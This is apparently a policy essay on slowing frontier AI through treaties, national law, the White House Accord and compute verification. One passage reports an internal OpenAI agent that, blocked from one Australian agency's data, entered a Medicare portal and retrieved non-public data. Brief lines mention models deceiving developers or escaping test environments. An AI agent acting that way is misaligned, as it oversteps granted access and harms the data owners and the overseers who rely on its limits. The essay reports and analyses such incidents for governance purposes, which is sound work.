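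In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) summarises the essay's three steps as outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The first is the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Governments would have to provide most of the global cooperation. They might also have to protect companies that agreed to slow down, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output.

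Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to hold back one of its own models. His argument would leave the decision to each company, and it does little about the competitive pressure described in the July letter, which Meta's chief scientist had signed.

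President Trump's response was more important, since both the letter and the essay depend on governments. Axios reported that by 14 September he had rejected guardrails on AI, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president. His administration has agreed to talk to China about AI incidents, but it has not agreed to develop the means of slowing AI down.

A treaty could slow AI with the same tools as a halt, by raising the limit on training compute each year instead of fixing it permanently. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold annually. If a treaty reduced this to a doubling while methods continued to improve threefold a year, effective compute would still grow sixfold annually, compared with about 13-fold before. Progress that used to take 12 months would take a little over 17. A treaty that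 did not restrict research would therefore slow AI much less than the limit on compute alone would suggest.

The two camps disagree most about timing. Supporters of pacing want the means to slow or halt AI development built now, with the decision on whether to use them left until the evidence is better. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, and that waiting makes a halt harder. They argue that chips will spread to more places and that, once a model can do dangerous work, inspectors will have to monitor how people use it as well as how developers train new ones.

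The July letter supports this reply but also exposes a weakness in the draft. Scher and colleagues assumed, based on the evidence available in August 2025, that existing models could not substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. If companies are close to automating AI research, a treaty that leaves today's models running would need checks on what those models do. The draft has very little on how such checks would work.

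### The price of a halt

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also create some openings for authoritarian government. They argue that people could keep using today's models, and that the agency could exempt safe projects in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, even if they exceed the training limit. But some of the medical benefits people hope for might come only from more capable general systems.

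A rough calculation shows how the length of a justifiable halt depends on the size of the risk. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 10% risk of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Around 60 million people die each year. If safe superintelligence could prevent half those deaths, a halt would lead to 30 million preventable deaths a year. After about 27 years, these would equal the expected deaths the halt had averted, even if it had removed the entire risk. With a 1% risk, it would take less than three years. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, or who expects smaller medical benefits, could justify a much longer halt, but a 10% risk doesn't by itself justify stopping for decades.

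The enforcer's power is another serious worry. Officials would know where every large group of AI chips was, approve medium-sized training runs and follow researchers' careers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They would limit officials' authority to narrow purposes and make the officials' work more transparent. This is a good reply to anyone who would leave AI companies alone, but it's less convincing against a treaty that gives officials fewer powers. Their two-country council would also leave the American and Chinese governments mostly supervising each other, with no one else able to overrule them.

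Enforcement could start a war. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A training run of 2×10²⁴ FLOP, half what DeepSeek-R1 needed, could therefore become grounds for an attack, although the attacker would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate. Scher and colleagues argue that writing the possibility of force into the agreement makes the consequences of cheating clear and lets members restrict the use of force. Supporters of deterrence have not agreed on what should trigger sabotage, so a written trigger would be an improvement. It is less certain that such threats would deter a determined government.

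Leaving existing data centres in place adds to this danger. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three hours. Building a superintelligence would presumably take much longer, but nobody knows how much longer, and a government that saw a rival expel inspectors might feel it had no time for sanctions or a vote. Destroying the chips would give everyone more warning. Scher and colleagues decided against it because the world would lose the use of today's AI, and because they think inspectors can monitor the chips.

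Many people reject the first premise. They may doubt that present methods can produce superintelligence, or expect developers to learn to control AI systems as the systems improve. Some AI companies hope to use AI to do much of the alignment research, so a short pause could be enough. Scher and colleagues respond that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to rely on, while stronger ones bring the danger closer. They add that a halt would give governments time to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power, so people could support it without expecting AI to escape control. Those reasons might justify a slower pace or stricter regulation, but a decades-long ban backed by air strikes is hard to justify without a substantial risk of losing control.

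## Whether governments can bind their own AI companies

A treaty on frontier AI would bind governments, but private companies train most of the models. If the United States promised that nobody on its territory would exceed some training limit, OpenAI and Anthropic would have no obligations to the treaty's other parties, so American law would have to impose the limit on them. Even the incident channel between Washington and Beijing depends on companies telling their own governments what went wrong.

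### What a treaty needs from national law

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model because it also regulates private firms that handle dangerous materials for ordinary purposes. Its Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, requires each party to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do. Each party must back this ban with criminal law that also covers its citizens abroad. It must also set up a National Authority, an office that deals with other parties and the treaty's international organisation.

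The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) lets each country decide how large its national authority should be. A country with little chemical industry may need only one or two officials in an existing ministry, while one with a large industry may need a separate agency. The British authority sits in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and handles declarations, inspections and licences.

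For AI, a government that wanted to keep a promise about frontier training would need at least the following:

1. A legal definition of the systems covered, so that a company knows before a training run whether the rules apply.
2. A national authority with technical staff, to enforce the rules and answer other governments.
3. Registration of large training runs and data centres, since officials can't check projects they haven't heard of.
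4. Testing before release, and before risky use inside the company.
5. Independent audit, because developers have an incentive to judge their own tests generously.
6. Incident reporting, fast enough for victims to protect themselves.
7. Access for inspectors to sites, records and models.
8. Penalties that outweigh the gain from breaking the rules, including the power to stop a run.
9. Protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people willing to reveal a hidden project.

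An agreement that covers only warnings could work with just a definition, an authority and a reporting duty, but a limit on training would need everything on the list.

Countries have found it much easier to set up an office for the Chemical Weapons Convention than to pass the laws it requires. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counts 192 of 193 parties with a National Authority in July 2025, but only 130 with laws covering all seven measures that the OPCW treats as the minimum. Another 27 had not reported passing any law, 28 years after the treaty took effect. These figures rely on governments' own reports. Many of the countries without full laws have little chemical industry, however, and an AI treaty would depend mainly on the few countries that host frontier developers.

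The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and international inspections of American chemical companies began only in 2000. The law also allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the Convention contains no such exception. Congress could weaken an AI treaty in the same way after negotiations have ended.

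### How present law compares

No jurisdiction has everything on the list. The main rules stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Rules | In force | Coverage | Maximum penalty | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No independent audit required by the Act; military systems exempt |
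| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | No registration, independent audit or inspectors |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | $1 million, then $3 million | No independent audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Same thresholds as California | $1 million, then $3 million | No government approval before training or release |
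| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Frontier models of six companies, with no numerical threshold | None | No authority, incident reporting or inspectors |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Models above a threshold for cyber capabilities | None | Voluntary for companies; no licensing power |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Services for the public in China, with no compute threshold | Fines under other laws; suspension of the service | Models that companies keep in-house; no independent audit |

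The EU's AI Act comes closest to binding AI developers. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's compute threshold, test the model for systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. But its power over American and Chinese developers depends on their wanting to sell in Europe. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

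The three American state laws mainly require openness. A large developer must publish how it manages catastrophic risks, and California can fine it for breaking its own published policy. Illinois will also require an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the other two laws have no equivalent requirement. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois law also protects employees who raise safety concerns.

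Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that these laws cover any developer with users in the three states, which in practice includes every major one. However, their threshold is 10²⁶ operations (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), ten times the EU's and a hundred times the limit on new training in MIRI's draft treaty. The fines are also small. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1.5 billion in the EU, but $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois, or 0.006% of its revenue.

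China already has some of the powers that US federal law lacks. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. Officials can inspect the service and make the company explain its training data and methods. The rules mostly cover content that services show the public, so a laboratory could train a powerful model for internal use without triggering them. But Beijing could extend them to dangerous capabilities without inventing a new kind of regulation.

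The US government relies on cooperation from its AI companies. Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the head of the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the government access to new models, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that those agreements did not make test results public or include every frontier company.

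The same order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence, including the covered models in some cases. A government that relies on these companies for its defences has a reason not to obstruct them. Yet that June the federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and Anthropic complied. The government can therefore act against a company in an emergency, but it lacks standing rules that other governments could rely on.

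State laws cannot easily fill that gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a December 2025 presidential order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and attached conditions to federal funding. Even if the laws survive, another country would have to deal with separate offices in California, New York and Illinois.

Defence is another gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds military exemptions in many of the laws it covers. The paper excludes defence rules because governments often don't publish them, so outsiders can't tell a secret rule from a missing one. A treaty partner would have the same difficulty.

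### The White House Accord

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, both during training and after release. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it independently. A committee of independent board members receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

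On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have its internal team and external auditor in place by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold the first board reviews by then.

Monitoring during training is a strength, since most current law focuses on release. But the companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no single testing method. One company's auditor could spend months trying to make a model misbehave while another's mostly reviewed paperwork, and both companies would have kept their promise. An auditor who found a serious fault would report it to the board but would have no duty to tell the government.

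The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a White House task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced it.

### The Medicare breach

The best test so far of reporting across borders comes from Australia. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to the Medicare statistics portal, which a second agency, Services Australia, runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament:

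- **18 June** (19 June in Australia): the agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** they confirm the flaw and take the portal offline.
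- **19 September:** the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The warning took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI attributed the reporting delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it would have been better to warn people with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

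OpenAI is based in California, where an incident-reporting law was already in force, but the breach probably fell outside it. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk, but that provision is hard to apply here. Even if the breach were reportable, OpenAI would normally have 15 days to report it and would not have to tell Australia.

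New York's law will set a 72-hour deadline, and Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports the same period in the Illinois bill. If OpenAI had faced that deadline and a duty to warn the victim, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But a deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten the weeks before discovery, and it gives a company a reason not to look too hard. A reporting law should therefore also require developers to monitor their agents and search their records. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have noticed the breach if OpenAI had not written.

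OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using some 7,000 processors. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, OpenAI's own reporting framework puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track" for publication. Delaying publication can be sensible while a flaw remains open to attack, but that isn't a reason to delay a private warning.

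Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. An Australian law could apply to OpenAI through its business there, but the logs and the engineers are mostly in the United States. Under a treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, OpenAI would notify an American national authority, which would call its Australian counterpart. The notification would at least not have gone to a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

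### Certifying countries instead of companies

Once a country has passed the right laws, other governments still need to know whether it applies them. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave the inspection of companies to national regulators. The system would work in four steps:

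1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies.
3. The organisation checks whether the law meets the standards and whether the regulator can enforce it.
4. Certified countries refuse imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified ones. They may also stop selling them chips and other inputs.

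Certification could require a country to apply these trade restrictions to uncertified countries. Governments are normally tempted to let others bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcing the system only by acting together.

The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar airlines from countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, also assesses whether a country's rules achieve 11 defined outcomes. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, treats such monitoring as a step beyond self-reporting. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons relies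 on self-reporting for its count of national laws.

Certification could appeal to Washington and Beijing because foreign inspectors would not need to enter their laboratories. But everyone would then depend on the national regulator. The FAA was among the most respected regulators in the world when it approved Boeing's 737 MAX, after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing's employees. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. The case shows that a good regulator can fail and that other countries can respond by closing their markets.

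Closing a market to AI is harder than closing it to aircraft, because a customs officer cannot tell which model wrote the code inside a product. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would need further development, and their plan excludes military AI. The trade rule, like the market bans Aguirre proposes, would also be hard to sustain if it meant giving up the best American models. A certificate would have more force once several countries could offer good alternatives.

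### Evaluators inside the companies

National regulators would still need to see what happens inside a laboratory. They could do this through the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September, who would work there continuously. The Accord provides only for an external auditor or evaluator, who could visit much less often.

An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and internal use, while someone who tests it shortly before release sees only the end of the process. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal, so a test before public release might have come too late. Evaluators on site could also ask engineers about a strange result the day it appeared.

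The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. These inspectors are government employees, and their agency can shut a reactor down. Evaluators at an AI company, however, are there by invitation. To do a similar job, they would need three things that governments could provide by law: access to logs and unreleased models, permission to contact the authorities without the company's approval, and funding that the company couldn't withdraw after a bad report.

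Auditors would also need firm criteria to audit against. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which is used to certify an organisation's system for managing AI. But a company can have careful procedures and still train a model that breaks out of its test environment. No team of evaluators could read 50 petabytes of records by hand, so they would also need their own computing power and probably AI tools that the company had not built.

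### Would voluntary commitments be enough?

Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and reasonable arguments support that view. The companies understand their systems better than any regulator and can change a test as soon as a new danger appears, while a FLOP threshold in a statute can go out of date. They also have some reason to behave well. OpenAI eventually reported the Medicare breach, although no law in force clearly required it to, and Meta held back a model over safety concerns.

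In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a review a year later that found progress on security and red-teaming (testing models by trying to make them misbehave), but less on public reporting. It is unclear whether the commitments caused this progress. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

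Companies have also loosened policies they wrote themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

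Some revision is healthy, since the first versions of these policies dealt with models that nobody had yet built. The two companies also faced the same competitive pressure that leads governments to consider a treaty. But a promise that weakens when a rival moves ahead is least reliable when other countries would most want to rely on it. California's law helps a little by requiring large developers to publish and explain major changes to their safety policies, but the state can't refuse a change.

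Voluntary commitments can reduce accidents and give legislators tested measures to copy, but a treaty limit can't depend on them. China would have no grounds for complaint against the United States if an American company rewrote its policy, unless Washington had promised to prevent it. The Accord will provide better evidence once its auditors start work in 2027, especially if one of them finds a serious fault and the company has to choose between fixing it and releasing a model on time.

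## Whether compliance can be verified

A government that has bound its own AI companies still has to convince other governments that the companies obey. Under a limit on frontier training, those governments would want evidence of three things:

1. Declared data centres do only what the treaty allows.
2. There are no large undeclared data centres.
3. Nobody is doing research that the treaty bans.

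Verifying any limit on training requires knowing about both declared and undeclared data centres. Research needs monitoring only if the treaty restricts it, as MIRI's draft does.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a set of checks is only about as strong as its weakest one. A state that wanted to cheat would do so where inspectors were least likely to notice. If inspectors had a 99% chance of catching a forbidden run in a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, the chance of catching a cheating state would be close to 30%.

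### Declared data centres

Some verification needs no new technology. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, compare serial numbers with a register and make sure that idle machines stay off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one place. A treaty that stopped all work on large groups of AI chips could therefore rely on today's methods.

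Very few people want that. Even MIRI's draft would leave existing models running, and a milder treaty would allow most training. Under either, inspectors would have to tell allowed work from forbidden work on the same chips, without learning companies' secrets.

Much of the research on this problem builds on a method that Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It would check a training run in five steps:

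1. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights from the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the code, the order of the training data and intermediate versions of the model.
3. An inspector picks some chips at random and retrieves their snapshots.
4. The developer shows which recorded run produced each snapshot.
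5. The inspector recomputes parts of that run on computers that both sides trust, and compares the results.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the shared computers, but would take too much computing power. Recomputing is practical because inspectors need to rerun only a sample. Rerunning 1% of a 10²⁴ FLOP run takes 10²² operations, which 100 H100s at 40% of peak speed would finish in about three days.

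The same training step can give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors would have to accept near matches. A false record of computation that nobody did might also pass. Researchers have designed extra tests for such records, but Baker and colleagues still list the problem as open.

Even a true record doesn't prove that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors can check for undeclared work by comparing the declared work with evidence from outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Equipment on the network would stamp the traffic with the time and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. If inspectors later asked about a particular hour, the operator would have to show that the declared work matched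 the fingerprints.

Electricity use gives another clue to whether chips are training a model. Chips in a training run compute, exchange results and start again together, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips answering users' questions have no shared rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) bases a statistical test on this difference. In its example, the rhythm is 0.9 cycles a second for training and 0.5 for fine-tuning. The signal is less clear at the edge of the site because the equipment that delivers the power can filter out some rhythms.

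Sensors closer to the chips avoid part of this problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws. The measurements cover training, inference (running a trained model) and work unrelated to AI, including bursts of training during declared inference. But a frontier cluster has tens of thousands of chips, so good results on one chip would not prove that the method works on a whole cluster.

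Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, across ten model designs, from signals such as power use and network traffic. But it did so on cooperative cloud systems, and Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. If inspectors monitored 10,000 jobs, ten of them forbidden, with a test that classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time, it would flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about 500 permitted ones. Fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real, so inspectors would need an independent second check before accusing anyone.

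The most direct evidence would come from the chips. Many chips already have secure boot, which allows them to start only with approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate for each job. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector test a model without either side seeing the other's data. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit.

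According to Ansari, Confidential Computing on Nvidia's chips did not, as of April 2026, support jobs spread across several chips, which includes all frontier training. The feature may also be insecure. Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions in 2024, and neither the United States nor China would readily trust chips from the other's suppliers. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

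Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers: security features on chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so verification could still work if one layer failed. They drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But they expect that states could evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

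The optimism in their working paper also applies only to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, not to small clusters. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 1.6×10²⁵ operations, 16 times MIRI's limit for new training runs.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines five families of possible agreements. According to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed, the report makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions so that its conclusions will be more robust. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without states or companies exposing their secrets. Governments might still refuse to allow such tools, even if they worked well.

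### Undeclared data centres

Inspectors can search for hidden data centres by following the chips or by looking for the buildings. New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few factories make them, and only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory they need. A registry would work like this:

1. The factory gives each chip a unique number and reports it to the registry.
2. Sellers and owners report every transfer.
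3. Data centres declare which chips they have installed and which they have scrapped.
4. Inspectors check a random sample against these reports.

The INF Treaty's inspection posts at missile factories are a precedent for verifying compliance. For 13 years, American inspectors at Votkinsk watched every truck that left the Soviet missile plant there (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026).

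Inspectors can detect a large diversion of chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips but 1,000 of them are missing. An inspector who asks to see 300 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only 100 were missing, the chance would be about 25%.

Inspectors do not always need to travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists video tours directed by a remote auditor as a relatively established method. A chip can also help prove its location by responding to a coded message from a server. No signal travels faster than light, so a response within two thousandths of a second means the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

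Chips sold before the registry began are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the others, 1.1 million were in China and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing could leave around a million unexplained. Epoch knew who owned most of the chips but had identified the buildings that house only 15% of them, although it looked only for large sites.

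Satellites can find many large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), and almost all of that power becomes heat. Removing that heat takes cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but none below that size. Sites with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

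Electricity records are less useful for identifying smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for officials to check individually. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 MW, the load of about 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power.

How dangerous a hidden site is depends on how quickly it could break the treaty. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. Sixteen chips would then manage 6.4×10¹⁵ operations a second and need about five years to reach 10²⁴. A site with 100,000 chips would need about seven hours. (MIRI's shorter times assume a less precise number format, which runs faster.) The same arithmetic gives the other times in this table:

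| H100s | Power | Would satellites find it? | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | No | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Probably not | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually, unless someone hides it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes, unless someone hides it very well | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

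Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training above a fixed amount of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft to 10²⁷ in two of the others. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed MIRI's limit in a month but would need 79 years to reach 10²⁷. A low limit leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but it requires inspectors to find much smaller sites.

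Deliberate concealment makes sites harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a state hiding facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also acknowledge that their estimate of the smallest reliably visible site, 10,000 chips, rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

People who know about a secret site can also provide evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards for whistleblowers and asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden data centre has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports it that year is 87% if 200 people know and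 18% if 20 do. Small sites are therefore harder to discover through informants, because fewer people know about them, as well as by satellite.

### How long a threshold lasts

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute threshold, or an equivalent measure, at which a method of enforcement stops working. In their analysis, the search for hidden data centres stops working first, at sites smaller than about 10,000 H100s. Monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones become more expensive as the threshold falls, but they do not fail in the same way because inspectors can deal with each chip separately.

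Better training methods push a treaty towards the breaking point. Suppose governments fear a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to produce today, and ban training runs above 10²⁴. They have a hundredfold margin. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, the margin lasts log 100 ÷ log *g* years:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Life of a hundredfold margin |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
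| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

MIRI's draft cites the estimate of a threefold rate, and the other rates show the effect of faster progress. Even at the slowest rate, the margin would run out before most AI chips could have built-in meters that count their operations. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, or five and a half to eight years in total.

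A single compute threshold cannot exempt ordinary models and also cover every dangerous one. Governments could lower the threshold as methods improve, but every tenfold cut would let a site a tenth of the size break the rule in the same time. They also face pressure to raise it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because developers keep using more compute.

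A model can also become more capable without another large training run. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, and a finished model may perform better if given more time on each question. Ansari therefore expects tests of what models can do to supplement limits on compute. These tests can reveal a dangerous capability, but Scher notes that nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model could do.

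Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a fixed level of compute or capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor frontier AI, so that governments could understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. That is a reasonable aim for a treaty that slows AI, but a halt lasting decades would also require slowing the research that makes such limits less effective over time.

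### Banned research

Scher, who also led the work on MIRI's draft, lists 28 methods that could support limits on AI research. Eight deal with secret projects, twelve with known AI organisations, five with the use of declared chips, and three with the spread of dangerous models and methods. He ranked them by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits, not by testing them. Several of these methods could work together at a known company:

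1. Researchers register their plans with inspectors before starting.
2. An AI system reviews their code and experiment logs, and reports only possible violations.
3. Resident auditors follow up these reports and interview staff.
4. Inspectors review training on declared clusters for methods that were unknown before the ban.

Reviewing declared clusters could also help expose secret projects. A group might develop a method on a few hidden chips, but would want a large cluster to make full use of it. If inspectors found the method in a declared training run, they could ask where it came from.

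Small experiments are the main difficulty for verification. Scher cites a study of the methods behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. A cluster that small is less than a thousandth the size of the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, and Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters.

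Some facts would help inspectors. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to learn which are worth pursuing. Probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the skill to advance the frontier, and many of them would stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

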